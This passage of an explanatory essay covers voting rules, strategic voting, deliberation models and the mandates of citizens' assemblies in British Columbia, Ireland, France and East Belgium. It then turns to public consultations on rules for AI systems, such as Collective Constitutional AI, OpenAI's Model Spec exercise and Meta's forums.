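Spreading money this widely means that some popular projects lose. *Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) examined 811 budget votes and found that Equal Shares tends to select more projects than greedy counting, but less popular ones. Voters may accept this. In a survey described in *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), people compared the two methods' results, labelled "Method A" and "Method B", and thought the Equal Shares result fairer.

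A group can also let a voting method allocate only part of its budget. The Kultur Komitee, the Winterthur arts committee, used a slider to see which projects Equal Shares would fund with different amounts. Members let Equal Shares allocate half the money, which funded 18 projects. Yang and Bachmann report that members also checked each winning project's costs and voted on whether to reduce them.

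### Strategic voting

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that every voting rule is open to strategic voting if three or more options can win and no single person decides the result. In some situations, a voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking.

In the eleven-voter example, B's five supporters end up with C, their last choice, under instant-runoff voting. If they put A first instead, A wins at once with seven first choices. Under the Borda count, two of C's supporters can make A win by moving B to last place, which cuts B's score to 18. Under a Condorcet rule, if B's supporters moved A to last place, C would beat A and become the Condorcet winner, so B's supporters would get their last choice.

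How easily voters can manipulate a Borda count depends partly on how organisers treat ballots that rank only some of the options. If a person's first choice always gets full points and unranked options get none, people can help their favourite by leaving its rivals off the ballot. Fox and Bruyns found that in 46.6% of the American elections, a group of voters could have used this tactic to get a winner they preferred. The figure fell to 22.3% when unranked options shared the remaining points equally.

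These percentages measure how often the tactic could have worked, not how often anyone used it. To use it, a group would have needed to know how others would vote and to coordinate thousands of ballots. Both are much easier in an assembly of 40 people who have talked for several days. Organisers can make the tactic harder by not taking trial votes on the final ballot.

Greedy counting mostly rewards the people who propose projects for acting strategically. It takes little account of cost, so they can gain by combining several projects into one or asking for more money. If the school and clinic roofs were one project costing 100, it would still win under greedy counting but would lose under Equal Shares, where its six supporters have only 60 between them.

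Equal Shares gives voters a reason not to vote for projects that will win anyway. In Wieliczka, a nature trail costing 100,000 złoty lost because its supporters had only 93,900 left, after 43% of them had helped pay for a more popular project. Another project fell two złoty short. It would probably have won if one of its supporters had not voted for a popular project that they also liked. If too many people reason like this, the popular project loses.

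### Voting after discussion in small groups

The spatial models described earlier, in which people prefer the options nearest to them, can also show how much small discussions improve a vote. The cost of an option is its total distance from everyone. A rule's distortion is the worst possible value of

cost of the option the rule picks / cost of the best option

over all positions that fit the ballots. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best option.

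Suppose coal and wind are two units apart. Five residents are exactly at wind, and five are halfway between the two but lean very slightly towards coal, so the vote is a tie. If the rule picks coal, the total distance is 5 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 15, compared with 5 for wind, so the ratio is 3. A rule that picks wind has the same ratio if the positions are reversed, with five residents at coal and five halfway but leaning very slightly towards wind. The ballots are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only rankings and makes no random choices can guarantee a distortion below 3.

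*Deliberation via Matching* pairs people who disagree and assumes that each pair picks the option with the smaller total distance. In the example, each of the five pairs has a total distance of 3 from coal and 1 from wind, so they all pick wind. Counting the pairs' choices alongside the individual votes lowers the guarantee to 2 when there are two options. With more options, the guarantee is 3. The best rules already achieve this without discussion, but they need more than the results of head-to-head votes. Rules that use only those results can't guarantee less than 3.11 without discussion.

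*Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* uses the Copeland rule, which picks the option that wins the most head-to-head contests. Without discussion, the rule's distortion is 5. If randomly chosen groups discuss and settle each contest, the distortion falls to 4.41 with groups of two and to at most 2.78 with groups of three, and it approaches 1 as groups grow. Large groups may not do as well in practice as the theory predicts, because pressure to conform also grows with group size.

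These results require each group to compare two options that the organiser assigns. If every group instead names its favourite from the full list, the distortion can be 3 again, however the organiser combines the groups' choices. Suppose everyone is just over one unit from a compromise, and each possible group has a favourite option that is one unit from its own members and three units from everyone else. Every group names its favourite, so none names the compromise. Organisers who run parallel groups should therefore have them compare the same options. The figures describe the worst case for idealised groups and don't predict how much a typical meeting would gain.

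*Anchored Sequential Deliberation* models a different process, in which one random pair after another revises a shared draft. Positions run from 0 to 1. If the draft is at O and the two people want U and V, the next draft is

(1 − λ) × median(U, V, O) + λ × O

where λ is the strength of anchoring, the pull of the current draft. With a draft at 0.2 and people who want 0.6 and 0.9, the next draft is at 0.6 without anchoring and at 0.4 if λ is 0.5.

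Anchoring makes the process slower but steadier. Suppose half the population is at each end of the scale. After ten rounds, the expected effect of the first draft has almost vanished without anchoring, but 35% of it remains if λ is 0.8. In the long run, stronger anchoring never makes the average result worse, and the worst-case distortion stays at about 1.21. Real groups rarely have time for enough rounds to get there, so whoever writes the first draft has considerable influence. Organisers can reduce this influence by starting several groups from different drafts.

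### Reporting a divided result

Unlike an election, which has to fill a seat, a consultation can report that the public is divided. In head-to-head comparisons from a 2021 election for Minneapolis city council, Robin Wonsley Worlobah beat Yusra Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. Instant-runoff voting elected Worlobah, while all five versions of the Borda count would have elected Arab. If these had been three policies in a consultation, naming any of them as the public's preference would have been misleading, and the honest choice would have been to report all three head-to-head results.

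Organisers should also report that opinion is divided when another reasonable rule would produce a different winner, or when the winner's lead is within the margin of error. If the authority still needs a decision in either case, it can use the rule the organisers announced in advance. But it should present the result as a fair way of settling the matter, without claiming that the public agreed.

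Reporting several options is better when the authority still has to find out something that could change the answer, such as the price of turbines. The report can then give the support for each option and people's second choices in case the favourite proves impossible. Reporting several options is also better when the authority can carry out more than one, as with a budget.

A minority report is useful when a recommendation reaches the assembly's voting threshold despite reasoned objections from some members. Voting preserves dissent by recording how many people disagreed, as Yang and Bachmann note, but it doesn't record their reasons. The dissenters should write the minority report themselves and state how many of them support it, which parts of the recommendation they reject and what would change their minds. Organisers can set a minimum number of signatures beforehand so that a single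 member can't take up too much of the assembly's report.

Suppose 32 of 40 members recommend a gas plant and eight vote against it. If the eight write that they would accept the plant with a different pipeline route, the council may be able to satisfy nearly everyone. If they write that they oppose burning any fossil fuel, no change of route will help, and the council knows it has to choose between the two sides.

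## Connecting the result to government action

The mandate is the authority's commitment about what it will do with the result. It determines whether the power district's council is free to ignore the recommendation and any minority report by the eight members who voted against the gas plant, however good that report is.

### Five mandates

| Mandate | What officials have to do | Their freedom to pick what suits them | Likely effect on participants |
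| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advice | Receive the report | Complete, and silence costs little | Little reason to work out details |
| Duty to respond | Answer each recommendation in public | Complete, but they have to defend each refusal | A reason to write proposals that are hard to brush aside |
| Referendum | Put the proposal to the voters | Limited to the wording, date and threshold | A reason to consider what the public will accept |
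| Agenda-setting power | Deal with a topic they didn't choose | They can reject the answer but can't avoid the question | A chance to raise neglected issues |
| Binding force | Carry out the decision | None | The strongest reason to be careful, but also to bargain |

An authority can combine several of these ways of connecting the result to government action. Results are rarely binding, and sometimes the law forbids making them so. In Belgium, only elected representatives can make public decisions, so every participatory process must remain consultative, as Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Country report Belgium* (2024) explains.

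The last column is partly guesswork, because researchers have not randomly assigned mandates to assemblies. Across 19 forums, Niemeyer and colleagues found only weak evidence that people argue more strategically when they expect to influence a complex decision. There is also little evidence on lobbying, since few assemblies have had enough power to be worth lobbying.

### Four assemblies and their results

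| | Mandate | Recommendation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British Columbia, 2004 | Referendum with a 60% threshold | A proportional voting system | 57.69% voted for it, so nothing changed |
| Ireland, 2016–17 | Advice, with a promised response | Replace the constitutional ban on abortion and allow it more widely | 66.4% voted to lift the ban, and parliament legalised abortion |
| France, 2019–20 | The president's promise to pass proposals on "without filter" | 149 climate measures | 10% to 20% adopted unchanged, depending on who counts |
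| East Belgium, since 2019 | Agenda-setting power and a duty to respond | 45 proposals from the first two assemblies | Politicians fully supported eight and partly supported 18 |

British Columbia's government couldn't ignore its assembly, because it had promised in advance to hold a referendum on the assembly's recommendation. The members voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates and each district elects several. To pass, the proposal needed 60% of all votes and a majority in at least 48 of the 79 districts. It won a majority in 77 districts but only 57.69% of all votes, so it failed. The government couldn't pick among recommendations, but the threshold it set kept the existing voting system in place even though most voters wanted to replace it. In a second referendum in 2009, only 39.09% supported the change.

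Ireland's government kept more discretion. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *About Citizens' Assemblies*, neither the government nor parliament has to accept a recommendation, but both undertake to consider it carefully and respond publicly. The Journal's *Citizens' Assembly recommends abortion to be allowed without restrictions* reports that 87% of members voted against keeping the constitutional ban as it stood. The assembly recommended allowing abortion without restriction up to 12 weeks, and for socio-economic reasons up to 22 weeks. A parliamentary committee studied the proposals, and the government called a referendum. The law that followed adopted only some of the proposals, allowing abortion on request up to 12 weeks but leaving out the socio-economic grounds.

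Abortion was also one of the Irish assemblies' better results. *What happens after a citizens' assembly?* (politicalreform.ie, 2018), by the political scientist David Farrell, finds at least some progress on eight of the ten topics that the earlier Constitutional Convention considered. But it counts as progress one referendum that the government lost and several that it had only promised. By July 2018, two topics had gone to referendum, and voters had approved one change, same-sex marriage. Farrell, who directed research for the convention, concedes that there was "undoubtedly" some cherry-picking.

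It is also hard to tell how much effect the assemblies had. Politicians may have used them as cover for changes the public already supported, in which case the assembly and the voters would have agreed anyway. Irish politicians' support for the assemblies may be unusual too. Saintraint and Suiter note in *Strategic Motivations and Normative Objectives* (2024) that few assemblies commissioned by governments elsewhere have led to changes in policy or constitutions.

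Ireland has since become less enthusiastic about assemblies. An assembly on gender equality recommended changing what the constitution says about families and about women in the home, and a parliamentary committee drafted wording for a referendum. In 2024 the government put different wording to voters in two referendums and lost both heavily. In the opinion article *Mamdani's New York is listening to its citizens. Why is Ireland not?*, Glennon writes that the government has set up no assemblies since, and blames the government's control over topics and follow-up. The case shows that officials can change a proposal substantially between the assembly and the ballot, though the committee's wording might also have lost.

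### Three counts of the same French proposals

President Macron promised in 2019 to send the French convention's proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to carry them out directly. The promise encouraged members to write something close to draft laws, with help from a team of lawyers. But a president can't commit parliament, as the prime minister had to explain to members at their first meeting. Macron later rejected three proposals: a tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the constitution's preamble. Ministers and parliament then weakened or dropped many others.

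| Count | What it covers | Unchanged | Modified or partial | Not adopted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foulon and Delage | The climate bill of 4 May 2021 | 12% | 70% | 17% |
| Courant | The bill and executive measures, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues | Longer-term effects, published in 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% |

The first count comes from *An Analysis of the Climate Bill*, which Foulon and Delage wrote for a climate consultancy. The second comes from *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate*, by Courant (2021), a researcher who observed the convention. The researchers examined nearly the same legislation within weeks of each other. They broadly agree on how much of the convention's work survived intact, but disagree on how far the government can weaken a proposal before it counts as rejected. For example, the convention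 wanted to ban advertising for the most polluting products. Courant lists this among the proposals the bill left out, while Foulon and Delage record that the bill banned advertising for fossil fuels.

The third count, in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025), has higher figures, probably in part because some policies take years to adopt and a count made in 2021 would miss them. The European Climate Foundation, whose head had co-chaired the convention's governing committee, commissioned the study, so it isn't entirely independent of the people who ran the process.

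All three counts also give every proposal the same weight. The convention wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train takes less than four hours. The bill lowered the limit to two and a half hours. Foulon and Delage say this covered only five routes, all unprofitable for Air France. This counts as a partial adoption, the same as a measure that lost only a minor clause. The government's own assessment found that the bill wouldn't achieve the 40% cut in emissions that the convention had to plan for. The convention's members gave the government's response about 3 out of 10.

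Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government favoured incentives over regulation and responded better to detailed proposals. Some of the adopted ideas had not been part of the political debate before the convention. This is better evidence of influence than the totals, because an authority can easily "adopt" what it was already planning.

The convention's members could have asked for a referendum on most of their proposals but chose to rely on parliament, and Courant reports that some regretted this choice. *Conflicts of Legitimacies in Representative Institutions* (Buge and Vandamme, 2022) examines the dispute between these members, who were chosen by lottery, and elected politicians over who could speak for the public. Some members of parliament saw the convention as another way for the president to bypass them.

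### East Belgium's permanent council

The parliament of Belgium's small German-speaking region wrote the mandate for its citizens' assemblies into law. A council of 24 former assembly members chooses the topics for new assemblies. Before the first assembly, the public suggested 23 topics. The council dropped ten that were outside the region's powers or too specific, and asked the public to sign in support of the rest. Only two, care work and inclusive education, reached the required 100 signatures, and each became the subject of an assembly.

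The assembly presents its recommendations at a public meeting. Four to six weeks later, politicians respond to each one and have to give detailed reasons for any refusal. A year after that, they report on what they have done. Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026) confirms that the recommendations are not binding.

Gebauer, Sautter and Reuchamps (2024), in *Le Parlement de la Communauté germanophone comme laboratoire de participation citoyenne*, sorted the politicians' final answers to the first 45 recommendations:

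| Answer | Recommendations |
| --- | --- |
| Full support | 8 |
| Support with minor changes | 7 |
| Support with major changes | 11 |
| Already exists | 9 |
| Refused | 10 |

The success rate could be 18%, 33%, 58% or 78%, depending on how many rows of the table count as success. The major changes could alter a recommendation's whole purpose. For example, the first assembly wanted several routes into nursing so that the region could compete with training in Germany, but politicians proposed easier access for people who already had a qualification in care. The table covers only political support, because it was too early to measure what the government had carried out.

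Politicians who must explain their refusals can still refuse, but their reasons become visible. Several recommendations failed because nobody had told the members which powers the region had or which policies already existed. The council now gives new members an information brochure. According to Deliberative Democracy Digest's *The Ostbelgien Model*, organisers also encourage members to justify their proposals more fully, so that lawmakers can use an idea even if they can't use its exact wording.

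Paris brings officials in earlier. Members of its permanent assembly worked with politicians and civil servants to turn 43 recommendations into 20 measures, and the city council adopted the resulting "Citizen Bill" in July 2024, as DemocracyNext's *From recommendations to implementation* (2025) reports. This avoids recommendations for things that already exist. But it also lets officials weaken a proposal without publicly refusing it, so the assembly should publish the original 43 recommendations alongside the final 20 measures.

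### People who did not take part

Most people affected by a recommendation never attended the assembly, so their reaction matters more than the members' satisfaction. Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere tested this reaction in 2023 with a survey experiment on about 3,100 Belgians. Participants read about a decision that politicians had made either alone or after consulting a mini-public. Consulting a mini-public raised political support if the government adopted all the recommendations. If the government ignored them, support was lower than when politicians decided alone. An authority that doesn't intend to act on the recommendations may therefore be better off not holding an assembly.

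A fair procedure may help people accept a decision they dislike, but it is unlikely to make them content with it. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues concluded in 2019, after many experiments on different ways of making decisions, that people's acceptance of a decision depends far more on whether they like the outcome than on the procedure. Their work wasn't specifically about assemblies, but in a German experiment on citizens' forums by Saskia Goldberg and André Bächtiger, respondents also judged a forum partly by whether they liked its recommendation. They preferred forums that were large, reached clear majorities and left the final decision to elected politicians.

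Support for assemblies in general is a poor guide to whether people would accept a particular result they oppose. Polls in Luxembourg find that most people want more assemblies, according to the Luxembourg Chamber of Deputies' *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (2025), but such polls don't measure how people would respond to a specific decision.

An assembly can change public opinion if people learn what it concluded. In Oregon, a panel of residents chosen by lottery studies a ballot measure, and the state prints its findings in the official voters' pamphlet. In an experiment during the 2010 campaign, reading the panel's statement sharply reduced support for a measure on longer prison sentences. The measure still passed, with about 57% of the vote. British Columbians who knew more about their assembly were also more inclined to vote for its proposal, but people who follow politics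 closely may differ from others in many ways.

In June 2020, 74% of people in one poll approved of the French convention's main proposals. Giraudet et al. (2022) concluded that the convention had created consensus among its members but had not generated significant support among the broader public. These findings can both be true if most of the proposals were already popular. The poll also asked about approval, which is easier to give than support for a measure that will raise one's own costs.

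### Lafont's objection

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that letting mini-publics make decisions would be undemocratic even if people accepted it and the decisions were good. On her account, people govern themselves only if they can endorse the laws they live under for reasons they have been able to consider. Members of a mini-public reach their conclusion after days of hearing evidence and arguments that everyone else has missed. If officials simply enact it, the rest of the population has to defer blindly. Lafont calls this a shortcut because it skips persuading other citizens.

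One could reply that the members resemble the public, so they show what it would think if it were better informed. Lafont answers that the lottery makes them resemble the public only as it was before the discussion. The more the discussion changes their minds, the less they represent what anyone else thinks. At America in One Room, for example, Democrats largely stopped supporting the newborns' bond. A government that dropped the idea because of this would be overruling Democrats elsewhere who still supported it and had never heard the arguments against it. Those Democrats also cannot assume that they would have changed their minds, since about a fifth of the Democrats in the room still supported the bond.

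The political theorist Hélène Landemore replies that citizens already defer to elected legislators, who also act on evidence that most voters never see. Millions of people can't all study every law, and a lottery opens the job to people who would never win an election. Landemore has a practical interest in the question, having served on the governing committee of France's later assembly on end-of-life care, as Chwalisz notes in *Politics Without Politicians*. The comparison with legislators is fair but incomplete, because voters can read a candidate's programme and remove a legislator who breaks it, whereas an assembly's members leave their role after the final vote. Landemore answers that the public could authorise assemblies in advance, for example by approving a constitution that creates them.

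Fishkin defends a more modest role, in which a deliberative poll gives officials and voters evidence of what people would think under good conditions. The usual alternative is opinion based on headlines and advertising. In 2017 Mongolia passed a law requiring a deliberative poll before parliament amends the constitution, but parliament still makes the decision. Mark Warren and John Gastil add that people can trust a mini-public without trusting it blindly, as they do with doctors and consumer reviews, and can withdraw their trust if they find a reason to. This works only if the mini-public publishes its evidence, votes and dissenting reasons.

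Lafont also wants mini-publics to inform public debate and challenge decisions, so the remaining disagreement is whether officials can act on a result before the wider public has been persuaded. The objection is strongest against binding assemblies and much weaker in Ireland and British Columbia, where the whole electorate could reject the proposal.

### After an online consultation

Online forums usually have the weakest mandate. Democracy Technologies reports that one policymaker called vTaiwan "a tiger without teeth" because the government didn't have to act on its results. vTaiwan nevertheless says that 80% of the 26 issues it discussed between 2015 and 2018 led to decisive government action. One was Uber, for which the government wrote new rules informed by what participants agreed on. But the 80% is vTaiwan's own count, and "decisive action" could mean anything from a new law to a decision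 not to regulate.

The government had also helped choose what vTaiwan discussed, so ministries were probably more willing to act on those issues than on others. Taiwan's official petition platform, Join, has a firmer mandate because the responsible ministry has to reply to any petition that gets 5,000 signatures. Join has also covered a wider range of subjects than vTaiwan, including drunk driving and child abuse, and has reached more older people.

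In Bowling Green, the county used the results in a planning project that had begun in 2023 with about 100 community leaders. Apolitical reports that the county was still writing its 25-year plan but had already used the results in one decision. It asked the federal government for funding to redevelop the riverfront, which the county's chief executive, Doug Gorman, said had emerged as a clear priority. In surveys after the consultation, 83% of participants expected it to improve the plan, and 96% of local leaders said the report helped them speak for residents.

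These are early and mostly subjective signs of influence, and a request for funding may not lead to a finished riverfront. A larger problem is that some 2,000 ideas were popular, so officials could find public support for almost anything they already wanted to do. They also don't have to explain why they passed over the rest. The county could limit this freedom with little effort by answering the 50 most widely supported ideas one by one, as East Belgium's politicians have to do.

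## Asking the public for rules for AI systems

A developer that accepts a rule such as "AI should be respectful" still has to work out how to change a model's behaviour to follow it, whereas a council's engineers know what to do when it agrees to move a pipeline. The developer can write the public's views into a text it uses in training, train the model on people's judgements of sample answers, or change a company policy, such as who can use a feature. With any of these methods, the developer's staff make decisions after the public has voted.

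### Collective Constitutional AI

In the best-documented attempt, in 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes each step.

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population on age, gender, income and region, but it couldn't track race. The team excluded people with no familiarity with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. These people therefore had no say in the rules.

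Participants used a version of Polis that required them to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The team wrote 21 seed statements, a third of them based on Anthropic's existing rules. Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 remained after moderation. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that new principles couldn't fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". A chatbot in 2023 had no way to report anything. AI agents can now send emails and fill in forms, so whether they should report illegal activity is now a real choice.

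The software found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The team ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the estimated agreement in each group. Anthropic's existing constitution, its written list of principles for the model, contained 95 distinct ideas, so the team accepted the highest-scoring statements until it also had 95. The cut-off score was 0.723, equivalent to 85% agreement in both groups. The team matched the length to reduce the risk of training problems, but this meant that the number of public ideas included depended on the length of the company's own document.

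Three people then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This replaced a standard with a comparison, so if both responses are rude, the instruction still favors the less rude one. The vote totals were also lost, so a principle that nearly everyone supported counted no more than one that barely made the list.

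Anthropic's training method, Constitutional AI, uses such principles in place of many human judgements:

1. The model writes two responses to a prompt, often one designed to provoke a harmful answer.
2. A language model reads one of the principles and picks the response that fits it better.
3. Many such choices train a second model to score responses.
4. Further training rewards the first model for responses that score highly.

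### What the public's principles changed

The team trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two texts shared about half their ideas. The public's constitution emphasised objectivity and access for people with disabilities more, and its rules more often promoted good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

The models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for the other) and on school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The public's model declined to give political opinions more often, but it explained why the moon landing was real when the other model refused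 to answer.

This controlled comparison is the experiment's great strength, and few public consultations have one. But only one model was trained for each constitution, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The tests also didn't measure whether either model followed its principles, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. Both models were trained on the same harmful prompts, to which a principle about clear language may rarely have applied. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such a model follows any particular principle in its constitution.

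*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because a bare majority couldn't get a statement past the 85% cut-off. However, people who were too few or too scattered to form their own opinion group had no protection. A proportional list would have included more of their views, but a single model can't follow contradictory principles. Developers can let users adjust a model's tone, but this doesn't work for rules that protect other people.

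The experimental model is now long out of date. In the Claude 3 model card, published in March 2024, Anthropic credits the research with one addition to the constitution of its commercial models, a principle on respecting the rights of people with disabilities. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document, written by its own staff, that explains the reasons behind the rules.

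### Later exercises

Several organisations have since asked the public about AI or other digital technology, using quite different methods.

| Exercise | Participants | Method | Documented effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 in the US | Wrote statements and voted on them | An experimental model, and later one principle for Claude |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Ranked chatbot answers | Changes to the Model Spec, including a clarified rule on political content |
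| Meta and partners, on AI agents, 2025 | 503 in India and the US | Deliberative poll | No specific change named |
| Global Dialogues, since 2024 | About 1,000 per round, worldwide | Answered questions and voted on one another's answers | Data that developers can choose to use |
| Taiwan, on fraudulent advertising, 2024 | About 450 | Online deliberation after a lottery | A law with duties for platforms |

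The Collective Intelligence Project runs Global Dialogues, which includes people from far more countries than the other exercises. The organization doesn't build models, so the answers affect an AI system only if a developer uses them.

In March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen people about scam advertisements, many of which used faked videos of celebrities. About 450 of those who replied, selected to resemble the population, met online in small groups. They strongly supported making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for victims' losses. In July, parliament passed an anti-fraud law that included both ideas. This is the clearest effect on policy in the table, but Taiwan had already introduced similar rules for investment advertisements in 2023, so the government might have extended them without the consultation.

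### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the 2025 exercise described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 invented chatbot requests and gave reasons, without reading the Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. Its rankings agreed with theirs about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience.

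The 80% agreement rate is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI notes that the ranking model had trained on data related to human preferences, so it might have agreed with people nearly as often without the Spec. Repeating the test with no Spec, or with an altered one, would show how much the Spec contributed to the agreement.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the reviewers clarified that models could write political content for a broad audience, and the October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes this permission. The reviewers refused to allow more political content tailored to particular people and postponed a decision on erotica for adults, although participants had supported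 both.

OpenAI refused to allow tailored political content because of the danger of large-scale manipulation. This concern is sensible, but participants were unlikely to think of it because OpenAI designed the study so that they judged one answer at a time. If they had first heard the arguments about mass manipulation and still wanted tailored content, it would have been harder to overrule them. OpenAI also didn't check with participants that the final proposals matched what they meant.

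A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), looked at people's reasons. It published about 15,000 criteria, many in participants' own words, for good answers to 986 of the requests. Some of the criteria contradict each other. For example, on the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per request, and the team says this selection often reflects the biases of the dominant views.

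The team then tested the criteria with 982 people and newly written answers. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The higher-scoring answer matched the crowd's overall preference about 75% of the time. The criteria therefore reflect the group's preferences better than an individual's, and training a model on them would move it towards majority taste.

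OpenAI's staff still control the text of the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, staff from several departments approve them, and public feedback is one of several sources of ideas. OpenAI also released tests of how well its models follow the Spec, and acknowledges that the models don't yet follow it fully. These tests fill a gap left by the 2023 experiment, because an outsider could use them to compare models from before and after a change that the public had asked for.

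### Meta's community forums

Meta has run forums with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab since 2022. The forums are deliberative polls in which groups of eight to ten people meet on Stanford's automated online platform. A 2023 forum asked 1,545 people in four countries what principles should guide generative AI. In 2024, another 887 people in five countries discussed how AI agents should interact with their users.

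In November 2025, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta for a forum on AI agents. Non-profits and academics checked the briefing for balance, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants were happy to let agents do repetitive or low-risk tasks but were wary of using them for complex medical or financial ones. They were more open to using agents for those complex tasks if the agent needed their approval before finalising anything. They also wanted agents to ask about their cultural preferences rather than guess them from location or language.

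These answers are more useful than a general call for safety, because an engineer can build an approval step. But companies have their own reasons to add one, such as avoiding complaints about unwanted purchases, so finding one in a product wouldn't show that the forum led to it. The only specific product change that Meta attributes to a forum is "mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds, which it traces to the 2022 discussion of bullying in virtual reality.

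Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) covers a second forum, held in November 2025, on AI glasses and other wearable devices, and compares the participants with a control group. One question Meta asked 550 people in India and the United States was who should decide the rules for this technology. The lab has also announced a 2026 forum with more companies on AI agents.

### Public bodies

Governments can also ask for rules on their own use of AI. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how the county government should use AI. They discussed bias, accuracy and the environmental effects of data centres, as well as how AI could improve services. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposals "with strong consensus", according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

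A county can act on such proposals more easily than a developer can, because it doesn't have to retrain a model. It can change its purchasing rules, give its staff new instructions, or decide not to use AI for a task. The number of approved proposals is little evidence of the assembly's influence, however, and readers would learn much more from a published response to each of the 35.

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to include local assemblies and global deliberation in international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, and the Global Citizens' Assembly. In July 2026, the campaign published recommendations for the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a United Nations process separate from the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys. In September, it held workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. The work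 is still preparatory and depends on governments agreeing to listen.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI models. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, argue that their agreement isn't enough to stop the AI race, because each lab fears the others and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. Landemore and Tang propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and governments.

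They describe the race as a "stag hunt". A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare. Suppose the stag is worth 10 to each hunter and a hare is worth 4, while a hunter who waits for a stag that escapes gets nothing. A hunter should stay only if the chance that everyone else stays is above 40%. If each of five other hunters has an 80% chance of staying, the chance that all five stay is 33%, so the hunter leaves. If each has a 90% chance, it is 59%, so the hunter stays. A modest increase in trust can therefore change the outcome without force.

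To have this trust, labs and governments need a way to verify that others have slowed down, and they need a witness whom every side believes. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. But Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators who work for the labs and apply the labs' own risk thresholds could reassure a rival. An independent assembly might be more credible.

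The argument works only if the players prefer a shared slowdown to winning. In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A government that believes this will keep racing even if it is certain its rivals have slowed down. This is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a credible witness doesn't help.

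A practical objection to assemblies is that they are slow. A national assembly usually spreads its meetings over several months, and a global one would also need worldwide recruitment and translation. AI models can improve a great deal in that time. A permanent assembly could respond faster, but it would still be better at setting lasting rules, such as which test results should halt training, than at judging each new model.

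Members would also lack the expertise to inspect a model or tell whether a safety test was sound. They could leave this to the evaluators and decide how much risk is acceptable, which isn't a purely technical question. This works less well when experts disagree about the size of the risk, because whoever chooses the expert witnesses can then strongly influence the result.

Representation is harder on a global scale. An assembly of 1,000 would have about one member for every eight million people, so a purely random draw would probably include nobody from a country of four million. In *Conversation with OpenAI*, an earlier discussion from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang argued that lotteries can work worldwide, citing a global assembly on climate. Tang also suggested letting everyone else help set the agenda through local meetings and online forums. This would bring in more concerns,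 but it doesn't answer Lafont's objection to mini-publics that make decisions, because billions of people would still have to accept a judgement without having heard the arguments behind it.

The assembly also couldn't force a lab to stop. Landemore and Tang reply that assurance, not coercion, is the way out of a stag hunt. But the assembly would depend on evaluators having access to the labs, which the labs now grant voluntarily. A law could guarantee this access, though the plan would then rely on the governments whose rivalry it is meant to overcome.

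### Who sets the question and who can ignore the answer

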